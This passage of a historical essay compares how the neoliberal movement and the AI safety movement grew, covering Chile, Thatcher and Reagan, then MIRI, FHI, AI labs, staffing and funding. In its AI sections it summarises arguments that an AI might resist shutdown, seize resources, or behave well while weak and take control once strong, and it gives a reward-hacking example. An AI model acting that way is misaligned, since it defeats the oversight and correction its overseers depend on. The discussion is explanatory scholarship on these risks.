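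The troubles of the 1970s did not immediately help the free-market side, because politicians first responded with more control. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, which led to the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. In the same speech he froze wages and prices for ninety days, a policy Friedman detested. Edward Heath's Conservative government imposed its own freeze in Britain the following year.

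Stagflation, high inflation and high unemployment at the same time, did more damage to the prevailing view. Many Keynesian economists had thought that governments could accept a little more inflation in return for more jobs. In a lecture in December 1967, Friedman explained why this would stop working. Higher spending raises employment at first, because prices rise faster than workers expect and labour becomes cheaper to employers. Once workers expect inflation, they demand higher wages to match it, and unemployment returns to its old level while inflation stays high. Edmund Phelps reached a similar conclusion independently.

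The 1970s proved them right. Oil prices quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and by August 1975 British inflation was above 25%. The best date for the opening is 1973, because ministers of both parties now had to say how they would stop inflation. Friedman had a policy ready and had also publicly explained the failure before it happened, which few movements manage.

Hayek won the Nobel prize in economics in 1974 and Friedman won it in 1976. Hayek shared his with Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish social democrat, so the committee was not endorsing free markets, but the prizes made both men harder to dismiss.

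### Chile

The first government to adopt much of the programme was Chile's military dictatorship. From 1956, the American foreign-aid agency paid for Chilean students to study economics at Chicago. By 1973 a group of them, later known as the Chicago Boys, had written a plan so thick that people called it "the brick". That September, General Augusto Pinochet overthrew the socialist president, Salvador Allende.

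Inflation was still above 300% a year when Friedman visited Chile in March 1975. He met Pinochet and recommended cutting public spending and money growth quickly and deeply. Within weeks the junta did roughly that and gave the Chicago Boys control of economic policy. The economy shrank by about 13% that year. Inflation eventually came down, but another crash in 1982 forced the state to take over much of the banking system.

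Vaughan credits the reforms with reducing inflation and poverty. The claim about poverty is doubtful, at least for the years of the dictatorship. About 45% of Chileans were still poor in 1987, according to official surveys, and poverty fell most under the elected governments that followed.

Read literally, the markers put adoption in Chile in 1975 and entrenchment in 1990, when a centre-left government took office and kept most of the reforms. But steps 3 and 4 of Hayek's theory are missing. The Chicago Boys did not need to win over the public, because the junta had closed parliament, censored the press and killed some 3,000 people. Chile fits Friedman's theory much better, but it also shows a danger in that theory, which is that someone who takes power by force can also use a plan that is lying around. Vaughan thinks the association with Pinochet did the movement incalculable damage.

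Ludwig Erhard, an economist who became a minister and joined the Society, freed most prices in West Germany in 1948. The Friedmans say later governments drifted away from his policies, and wonder whether this happened because one man had acted without a change in public opinion. Chile's reforms lasted although they had even less public support at the start, so public support cannot fully explain why reforms last. Pinochet's constitution, which made many laws hard to change, probably also helped Chile's reforms survive.

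### Callaghan and Carter moved first

In September 1976 the Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party's conference that a government could no longer spend its way out of a recession. His government was about to ask the International Monetary Fund for a loan, and over the next few months it cut planned spending and announced a target for the growth of the money supply. In America, Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, signed a law deregulating the airlines in 1978 and appointed Paul Volcker to run the Federal Reserve in August 1979. Volcker restricted the money supply that autumn, more than a year before Ronald Reagan took office.

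Perhaps any government would have turned to tight money under pressure from inflation and the financial markets, since two centre-left governments did. Callaghan's chancellor, Denis Healey, was not a believer in monetarism, the doctrine that controlling inflation means controlling the money supply, but he needed lenders to believe that he would get inflation down. Daniel Stedman Jones emphasises this in *Masters of the Universe* (2012), arguing that politicians took up monetary control for practical reasons before anyone took up the wider free-market philosophy.

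Yet Callaghan's speech is also a good example of permeation. Peter Jay, his son-in-law and the economics editor of *The Times*, had already been arguing for similar ideas in print for some time when he drafted the famous passage. The movement reached a politician who was not a member through someone he trusted, as the Fabians had done with Liberal candidates. Inflation forced Callaghan to act, and people influenced by Friedman supplied some of his words and policy.

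None of this satisfies the adoption test. A government can drop a monetary target whenever it likes, and airlines are only one industry.

### Thatcher, Reagan and New Labour

Thatcher took office in May 1979. Before then, when a colleague's paper urged the Conservatives to take a middle way, she had banged a copy of Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* on the table and said that this was what the party believed. In her first year in office she cut the top rate of income tax on earnings from 83% to 60% and abolished controls on moving money abroad. Her government went on to restrict strikes by law and sell state industries. The adoption marker therefore falls in 1979, although much of the programme took another decade.

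After Reagan won the American presidential election in November 1980, the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave his team a thousand-page manual of proposals. Lent reports an estimate that the administration adopted 775 of them, but that count includes proposals Reagan would have carried out anyway. Checking which of Friedman's 1962 demands were met is a fairer test, because he made them long before any government was likely to act on them.

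| Demand in *Capitalism and Freedom* | What had happened in the United States by 1997 |
|---|---|
| Floating exchange rates | The dollar floated from 1973, after fixed rates had broken down |
| An end to conscription | The draft ended in 1973 |
| A fixed rule for the growth of money | Congress never passed one, and the Federal Reserve dropped strict targets in the 1980s |
| A flat income tax of 23.5% | The top rate fell from 91% in 1962 to 28% in 1988, then rose to 39.6% |
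| School vouchers | Milwaukee started a small scheme in 1990, but there was no national one |
| An end to licences for doctors | No change |

The two clearest successes came before Reagan. Friedman contributed directly to one of them as a member of the commission that advised Nixon to end the draft, though the Vietnam War had already made conscription very unpopular. The demand most closely associated with him, a fixed monetary rule, failed even while his admirers held office.

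In Britain, Thatcher's main reforms became entrenched under the Labour government elected in 1997. Its leader, Tony Blair, had persuaded the party in 1995 to replace Webb's clause on common ownership. Over a full first term, to the election of 2001, he left the big privatised utilities in private hands, kept the top rate of income tax at 40% and retained most of Thatcher's strike laws. He did introduce a national minimum wage, a policy Friedman had opposed since at least 1951.

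The Labour politicians who wanted to reverse Thatcher's policies lost the election of 1983, and their party changed its mind over the following decade. Labour was arguably no longer an opponent by 1997, but that still seems the right date, because a movement can hardly entrench its policies more firmly than by making its opponents give up on repeal.

### Luck, exaggeration and rich friends

Muehlhauser accepts the outline of the success story but thinks it gives too little weight to luck and to business, and may exaggerate how dominant neoliberal ideas became.

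His argument about luck relies on Stedman Jones, who points to several events that could easily have gone differently. In 1980 Labour MPs chose the left-winger Michael Foot as leader over Healey by 139 votes to 129. If six of them had switched, Thatcher would have faced a more moderate opponent during a deep recession. She might also have lost the next election without the Falklands War of 1982. These are reasonable points about Britain, but they do not explain why François Mitterrand in France and a Labour government in New Zealand also turned towards markets in the 1980s. Luck probably had more effect on who led the change and when it came than on whether it happened.

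Friedman's own account is the best evidence that the movement's success has been exaggerated. In his 1986 speech he said that America was further from a free society than it had been thirty or forty years earlier. Government spending had risen from 25% of national income in 1950 to 44% in 1985. *Capitalism and Freedom* listed fourteen things the American government did that he thought it could not justify, and the government had stopped only one, conscription. Friedman may have had a reason to understate the movement's success, because he was speaking at a banquet for supporters, who might have given less to a cause that had already won. Spending is also a poor measure of privatisation, tax rates or union law. Even so, the movement did not get the small government it wanted.

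Muehlhauser considers the role of business the most important qualification. Large companies and wealthy people could expect to benefit from neoliberal policies, were well placed to promote them, and did so aggressively from the 1970s. David Harvey, a Marxist geographer, goes further in *A Brief History of Neoliberalism* (2005), treating the whole movement as a project to restore the power of a wealthy class. His best evidence is that governments kept bailing out banks while professing a free-market theory that says reckless lenders should bear their losses. Fear of a general banking collapse could also explain the bailouts, so they do not prove Harvey's case, but they do show that governments often set the theory aside when it threatened powerful firms.

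If business support was decisive, a movement that wants to restrain a profitable industry cannot simply copy the Mont Pelerin Society's method, because it would have to find its money elsewhere.

Relying on this money had drawbacks, though. In 1951 Friedman wanted the state to prevent monopolies, but Chicago economists later came to regard most of them as fairly harmless. Big companies preferred the later view, though that does not prove that their money produced it. Business donors caused trouble more openly in the American conservative legal movement, a closely related campaign. Its first law firms had close ties to local businessmen, who abandoned free-market principles whenever a government favour suited them. Friedman had the same complaint about businessmen who wanted freedom for everybody else and a tariff for themselves. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz urged the legal movement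 to depend less on business, and the firms that followed his advice won far more important cases.

The constituency does not have to be rich in the ordinary sense either. The Fabians had little money and no reason to expect any from industry, but the trade unions had millions of members, regular subscriptions and a direct interest in much of what the Fabians proposed. Both movements had a large organised group that stood to gain from their ideas and could keep paying for politics year after year.

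## The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute

AI safety began with no trade unions or large companies behind it. Its founders met on the Extropians email list, where transhumanists discussed the far future in the 1990s. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Two of the regulars were Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosophy student, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American teenager who had quit school to teach himself. Yudkowsky later started the Singularity Institute, which was outside academia, and Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University.

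### Founded to build the machine

Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. He used "singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, and he wanted it to happen soon. Until 2006, the institute stated its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

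Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set a target date of 2010 and said he would prefer 2005. In the email announcing the plan, he proposed to start with open-source AI software that would spark an industry. By January 2001 he thought he had a quicker method. In an email exchange that month, a sceptical reader quoted him as saying that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers, and asked where the project plan and the funding were. He also wrote that a hundred million dollars a year would give him a reasonable chance of succeeding by 2005, and that the institute hoped to finish in about 2008.

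Yudkowsky said these dates were targets, not forecasts, but he still meant to finish within ten years, so he was not planning a campaign of several decades. Unlike Webb and Hayek, he also did not need to change educated opinion. If a few programmers could build a benevolent superintelligence, there would be no reason to spend years persuading professors and ministers. The founding marker still falls in 2000 because the same organisation has continued without a break, though in that year it was an engineering project and hardly an ideas movement.

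### When did the institute turn to the dangers?

Many accounts say that in 2005 the Singularity Institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and began working on its safety. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, finds the date unclear. Documents from the time narrow it down, though they suggest the change was gradual.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in June 2001, Yudkowsky already expected the first self-improving AI to have nearly absolute power over the physical world. He thought its builders could deal with this by giving it the main goal of becoming friendlier and designing it to correct its own idea of friendliness as it learned.

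Between 2000 and 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, and came to believe that it would have no particular reason to care. He has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. In 2003 the Singularity Institute also abandoned Flare, a programming language it had been designing for AI, and in 2007 it rewrote the purpose on its tax forms. Its 2011 strategic plan described its job as making sure that advanced machine intelligence benefits society.

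Yudkowsky's own turn to AI safety is best dated to about 2003, and the institute's to 2007. In 2007 he still wanted to build a superintelligence, but only after solving the safety problem.

### Why they expected danger

The case that the two institutes developed depends on three ideas.

The mathematician I. J. Good described the *intelligence explosion* in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual task will also be better at designing machines. It can then design a better one, which can design a better one still. Bostrom later wrote this as a simple equation:

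rate of increase in intelligence = effort spent on improvement ÷ difficulty of further improvement

The top line grows slowly while people supply all the effort, but once the machine supplies most of it, the top line grows as the machine gets smarter. Whether that produces an explosion depends on how quickly the bottom line grows too, and nobody has measured that growth for such a machine.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, can be combined with almost any goal. A machine could have a great deal of that skill and use it to make paperclips, an example he published in 2003. Yudkowsky did not yet believe this in 2000.

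*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some things help with nearly every goal, so a machine with a harmless goal could still be dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed this out in 2008. A machine built to make paperclips will make fewer of them if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire money, computers and raw materials, including the ones we need.

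"Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by researchers from both institutes on how easily people can correct a machine, examines why even an off switch is hard to add. Suppose a machine maximises a score, and its designers decide how much a shutdown is worth. If they set the value too low, the machine resists being switched off. If they set it too high, the machine tries to provoke them into switching it off. If they make it exactly indifferent to a shutdown, it takes reckless gambles, because it can always fall back on a shutdown when a gamble goes badly.

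All of this assumes a machine that pursues a single goal as hard as it can. Burden objects that humans don't behave this way, so general intelligence evidently doesn't require it. Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Oxford institute, argued in 2019 that companies would mostly build collections of specialised AI services, which need no overall goal. Both objections weaken the claim that disaster is the default outcome, though neither disproves the danger, since someone might build a goal-seeking machine anyway.

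### LessWrong, the summits and a new name

In an April 2003 email, Yudkowsky said that the institute needed bright programmers and mentioned writing a book on rationality to attract them. He ended up writing for a blog instead, *Overcoming Bias*, which the Oxford institute started in November 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson as its leading contributor. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for more than two years. His essays on clear thinking, which readers call the Sequences, became the core of LessWrong, the forum he launched in 2009.

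This was the institute's first really long-term effort. Most of the essays were about reasoning, not AI, and the people they attracted would take years to become useful. It was closer to the Fabians' lecturing than to anything the institute had planned in 2000, although Yudkowsky was looking for a few exceptional researchers, while the Fabians would talk to any working men's club.

The institute also found richer supporters. It moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel agreed that winter to match up to $100,000 in donations. From 2006 it held an annual Singularity Summit, where the founders of the AI company DeepMind met Thiel, who invested in their company.

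By 2010 outsiders knew the institute mainly for its warnings. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and one of its advisers, attacked those warnings in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He took the idea to be that building advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He did not deny that there were risks, but he doubted that engineers would produce a mind with more or less random goals. He also complained that nobody at the institute had written out a careful argument for its view.

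Luke Muehlhauser took charge in 2011 and made the institute more professional. He later wrote the Open Philanthropy case studies described earlier, so the comparison of AI safety with the neoliberals came from a former head of one of the field's two founding organisations.

The institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013. It had agreed to find another name in December 2012, when it sold its summit to Singularity University, so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. Burden dates the change to 2012, but the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* correctly gives 2013.

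MIRI now worked almost entirely on mathematics. Its researchers wanted to understand how an ideal reasoner would behave before anyone built a powerful AI. Their best-known result, *Logical Induction* (2016), describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet.

### MIRI gives up on its own research

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results secret, in case they helped companies build dangerous AI faster. Outsiders therefore could not judge the work it had begun in 2017, and have only MIRI's own account of how it went.

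MIRI admitted failure in December 2020, though people usually date the admission to 2022. It told supporters that neither Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares, then its executive director, had enough hope left in that research to keep it as the main effort. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote, in a post framed as an April Fool's joke, that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to die with a little more dignity. He was serious about the pessimism, and in June he published a long list of reasons for it.

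MIRI's new strategy, which followed in January 2024, put policy first, communication second and research third. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it hired a small team to work out how governments could enforce such an agreement. It thought success unlikely, but the public reaction to ChatGPT had persuaded it that governments might listen. MIRI now says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the default outcome is human extinction.

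Yudkowsky and Soares took this case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing it line by line. In their view, this can leave the system with aims that nobody chose and nobody can read off the numbers. If such a system were far more capable than people, those aims would decide what happened to us. They want an international ban with close monitoring of advanced chips, and governments ready to destroy data centres that break it.

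The book became a bestseller, but it did not unite the field. MacAskill, who takes the risk from AI seriously, was disappointed that the book did not properly answer years of criticism of its authors' older arguments.

MIRI turned to politics after two decades of scholarship because it thought the scholarship had failed and time was running out. Hayek also expected politics to follow scholarship, but he expected politicians to come round after the scholars had succeeded. MIRI's arrival in politics is therefore poor evidence that its earlier scholarship is now producing results.

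### The institute at Oxford

In 2005 James Martin, a technology writer and entrepreneur, gave Oxford what was then the largest donation in its history, more than £70 million according to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025). A small part of it paid for Bostrom to open the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and run it for three years. By most accounts Bostrom had won Martin over at university dinners, though Bostrom does not remember any single dinner being decisive.

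The safest date for the institution marker is 2005, when FHI was founded. A lenient reader could choose 2001, when the Singularity Institute was already supporting Yudkowsky, but he was a single researcher, while FHI soon had a director and three researchers.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did not begin as an AI institute. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of improving human abilities, for instance with drugs that sharpen memory. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the final report by one of its first researchers, describes how FHI had to study whatever it could get funding for. Later an insurance company, Amlin, gave it £0.9 million to investigate flaws in the industry's risk models. Researchers did the work they cared about in between these projects.

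The final report lists just over £4 million from Martin's school, Amlin and private donors up to 2016. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that pays for much of AI safety, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. But it left much of the 2018 grant unspent, because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, was slow to hire for it and then stopped. Sandberg concludes that long-lasting money with few conditions is worth more than a large sum.

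### *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest, and Oxford University Press published it in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Its argument, much simplified, goes like this:

1. Machines will probably exceed human intelligence at some point, by one of several routes.
2. An intelligence explosion could put the first such machine so far ahead that nobody could stop it.
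3. By the orthogonality thesis, we cannot count on its having goals that we would like.
4. By instrumental convergence, it would have reasons to take control whatever its goals were. It might behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong, so testing it beforehand would not settle the matter.
5. People therefore have to solve the "control problem" before they build it, either by limiting what the machine can do or by giving it the right goals.

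Yudkowsky had made many of these points before. Bostrom organized them, considered the alternatives and wrote for readers who had never visited LessWrong. He was also far less certain about timing than Yudkowsky had been in 2000. He reported surveys in which the typical AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and he suspected that the second figure was too high. Given that uncertainty, it made sense to build up a field over decades.

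The book was a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Altman helped to found OpenAI the following year. Ough suggests that Altman and others like him might have been less interested in building such machines if Bostrom had described their power less vividly. No one can test that, but the older movements did not run quite the same risk. A businessman who read *Fabian Essays* might have become a socialist or an opponent of socialism, but he could not have built the thing the Fabians feared.

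### Which text is the programme?

The programme marker needs both a problem and a remedy, and at least five texts offer them.

| Text | The problem | The remedy |
|---|---|---|
| *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) | Nobody is building superhuman AI fast enough | A project to build it by 2010 |
| *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | A self-improving AI could gain almost unlimited power | A design for its builders to follow |
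| Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) | Powerful AI could arrive before anyone can make it safe | Early research on Friendly AI |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | The first superintelligence could take control and pursue goals we would hate | Research on control, and cooperation between the projects building AI |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | A superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | An international ban |

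The first belongs to a cause that Yudkowsky soon abandoned, and the second is a technical proposal to other builders. The 2008 chapter comes closer and could be defended as an early date, but the best date is 2014. If one of the institute's own advisers could not find the full argument in writing two years after the chapter, an ordinary outsider would have had little chance of finding it.

A weakness of *Superintelligence* (2014) as a programme, however, is that it gave legislators almost nothing to put in a bill. Bostrom mostly addressed his requests to researchers and donors. He asked for work on the control problem, more capable people to do it, and a shared commitment among developers to use superintelligence for everyone's benefit. Anyone could check whether parliament had passed each item of the True Radical Programme, but it is much harder to judge whether Bostrom's proposals have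 been adopted. The ban proposed in 2025 is as clear a demand as any the Fabians made, but many people in AI safety do not support it, so it cannot represent the whole movement.

### Why Oxford closed the institute

In late 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Senior researchers left, and younger ones could not stay when their contracts ended. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

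Sandberg mainly blames bureaucracy. An administrator worked out that getting one small grant into FHI's account had taken 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also admits that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of the university, and outgrew its informal way of working.

Other former staff are more critical of the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior manager there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, wrote in his August 2021 resignation letter to Bostrom that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Another manager told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world.

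The university has said very little about the closure. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided to close FHI after doing so. It also acknowledged the institute's contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI.

Two scandals came between the hiring freeze and the closure. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency company of Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to effective altruism, collapsed in fraud. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. He says the university told him that the email had nothing to do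 with the closure. The scandals can't have helped, but they came at least two years after the hiring freeze, so they don't explain how the trouble began. A quarrel over administration fits the dates better, although the faculty has never given its side in detail.

### Was it the field's London School of Economics?

FHI did for AI safety some of what the London School of Economics and Chicago did for the older movements. It made an odd subject more respectable. In 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee, which would have been less likely to invite the head of a private institute in California. FHI also gave people time to think about AI when the field had few other jobs. Its AI governance programme began in 2017 and left the university in 2021 to become a successful independent centre. Ough counts dozens of former staff in AI companies, think tanks and government bodies. Ord, who stayed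 at FHI until it closed, is now at Forethought with MacAskill.

Some of this would have happened anyway. Sandberg himself says people outside FHI did most of the field-building on many of its topics. Ough thinks the world would have taken up AI governance without FHI, but later and with fewer trained people. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, considers much of its research poor and possibly harmful, because it treated each risk separately and neglected the institutions that produce the risks.

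The larger difference is in teaching. Webb's school and the Chicago economics department taught students year after year, most of whom never joined any movement but took what they had learned into government, business and other universities. FHI's researchers did not have to teach, and FHI began funding doctoral students only in 2018, two years before the freeze. It was also in a philosophy faculty, while the people who would build AI were mostly studying computer science. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell set up at Berkeley in 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, is closer to the Chicago model because it trains doctoral students in the discipline it hopes to change.

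FHI was also much easier to close. The London School of Economics had its own governors, and Chicago's leading economists had permanent posts. FHI hired people for two or three years at a time, partly because Bostrom wanted to take chances on unusual candidates and keep only the best. About 30% got an extension. The short contracts helped make FHI an exciting place to work, but they also meant the faculty could close it by letting them run out.

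## Money, recruits and posts in AI companies

In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind, to Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's main donor. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe DeepMind as the first AI company to set out to build AGI. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked to him about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, and Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day. Thiel invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind, according to Business Insider.

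The Singularity Institute was by then warning about superintelligent machines, and it had helped DeepMind, which hoped to build one, find its first investor. Legg took the warnings seriously, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his number one risk for the century. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another of the institute's donors, also bought shares in DeepMind. In a reply to the forum comment *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

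### From Puerto Rico to Anthropic

Hassabis also attended the conference that brought AI safety to mainstream AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark had helped found in 2014, held it in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and kept journalists out. An open letter from the meeting called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It did not mention extinction, which made it easy for researchers who had never read Bostrom to sign. A few days later Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly at universities.

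In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December. Its backers promised $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $135 million in donations.

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both attended OpenAI's founding dinner, each led its safety team for a time. Campos and Schiff group them with Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, as the people who moved the field away from MIRI's outlook. MIRI expected AI to improve suddenly, after which experiments would come too late. Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky expected more gradual progress, which would let researchers learn to control powerful systems by practising on weak ones. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016),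 by Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues, restated the old worries as problems that could be studied in weak systems, and that a graduate student could work on without having any opinion about superintelligence. In one example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess closes its eyes.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its announcement of the grant that Amodei and Christiano advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Christiano also left and started a non-profit whose team for testing AI models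 became the independent organisation METR.

A safe date for the permeation marker is 2017. By then Legg was a senior scientist inside Google, and the head of the field's largest funder sat on OpenAI's board. A more lenient date could be 2016, when Amodei joined OpenAI. But the Fabians of 1892 held public office, and counting only government posts would require a later date.

### How many people work on it?

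The earliest figure comes from someone who was around in 2015 and guessed from memory that at most 30 people then did what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. He was commenting on Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which has the fullest count so far. McAleese had counted about 400 full-time workers in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, advocacy and similar work. For 2025 he counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, or 1,100 in total.

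McAleese listed organisations and guessed from each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications how many people worked on AI safety full-time. His guesses could be too high or too low. He included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work mostly on the present harms of AI, but he counted only 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, where a commenter thought there were more than 40. Another commenter noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upwards, which would suggest that the current total is also too low, perhaps by half or more. His *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* had prompted similar arguments in 2022, for instance over whether policy staff should count as researchers.

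The fivefold rise in non-technical workers is therefore partly due to a longer list. The rise in technical workers is easier to believe, because their number exceeded the 484 his earlier model had predicted for 2025.

Only about 110 of the 1,100 people McAleese counted worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which is surprisingly few for a movement with such close links to these companies. He left out people who worked on safety part-time, and anyone who joined a company out of concern about AI but then worked on making its models more capable.

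### How much money does it get?

Funding figures are harder to compare than head counts, because most of them cover a single donor.

| Year | Money for AI safety | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About $7 million | First awards from the Future of Life Institute's programme, for projects lasting up to three years |
| 2020 | About $50 million | An estimate by 80,000 Hours for the whole field |
| 2016–2023 | About $40 million a year | Open Philanthropy's total of $330 million, as Campos and Schiff report it, spread over eight years |
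| 2024 | $168 million | Open Philanthropy's commitments |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same funder's commitments, under its new name |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same funder's projection for the full year |

The last three figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and cover technical safety, security and field-building. They are commitments, some of which grantees may spend over several years. The pace has still risen sharply. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

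Other donors add perhaps another 50%. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives estimates for several of them in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. The running total on its website grew by $177 million in the first half of 2026, a rate of about $350 million a year. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, planned to give $20–40 million. This brings the total for 2026 to around $1.5 billion, if no grants are counted twice.

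That sum is small compared with what the industry spends, though it would have seemed absurdly large to anyone in the field ten years ago. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Donors to AI safety spend about 20 cents for every $100 of that investment. Some of the investment has nothing to do with AI, and the companies also fund their own safety research, but neither correction would narrow the gap much.

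### Recruitment, and the missing public

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how this small group gained influence. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and a way of deciding what is true. Four activities hold it together:

- *Web forums and career advice.* A student reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, then joins the forums and asks for advice on what to do with their life.
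- *Forecasting.* Members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster.
- *Research on AI safety.* Much of it appears first on the movement's own forums.
- *Prize competitions.* Donors offer money for good answers to the questions they care about.

The student in this example eventually takes a job at a company that builds large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Ahmed and colleagues argue that members keep a voice in debates about AI by taking jobs like this in companies, universities and policy organisations. Their argument is convincing, but the effect of these jobs on the debates is hard to measure. Ahmed and colleagues also credit part of the field's sudden prominence to the money that Bankman-Fried's fund handed out in 2022. His company collapsed that November, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably did more to make the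 subject famous, because millions of people could try it for themselves.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, is more suspicious of the recruiting. She spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online and analysed 4,836 texts. She concludes that the movement presented itself to newcomers as being about global poverty and malaria nets, which gave it credibility, and then led some of them towards AI. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and often came round to existential risk. This supports her account, but he wrote it in public, and it also fits a more innocent explanation, that people heard the arguments and changed their minds.

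Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths. One of their programmes, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Many fellowships of this kind accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet together they may train more than 2,000 people in 2026, roughly twice as many as worked in the whole field the year before. Many of them will presumably have to look for work elsewhere, and AI companies pay much better than non-profits.

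Ordinary members of the public have had little part in this. Campos and Schiff describe a sector led by experts and wealthy donors, working on an issue few voters cared about until ChatGPT. They trace this partly to an early decision to treat the danger as a technical problem. If the solution is better computer science, people who can't program can't help, whereas anyone can eat less meat or join a climate march. Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist, had made a similar criticism in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). He thought researchers worried about making a machine obey its programmer but ignored the economic system that would determine what the programmer asked for.

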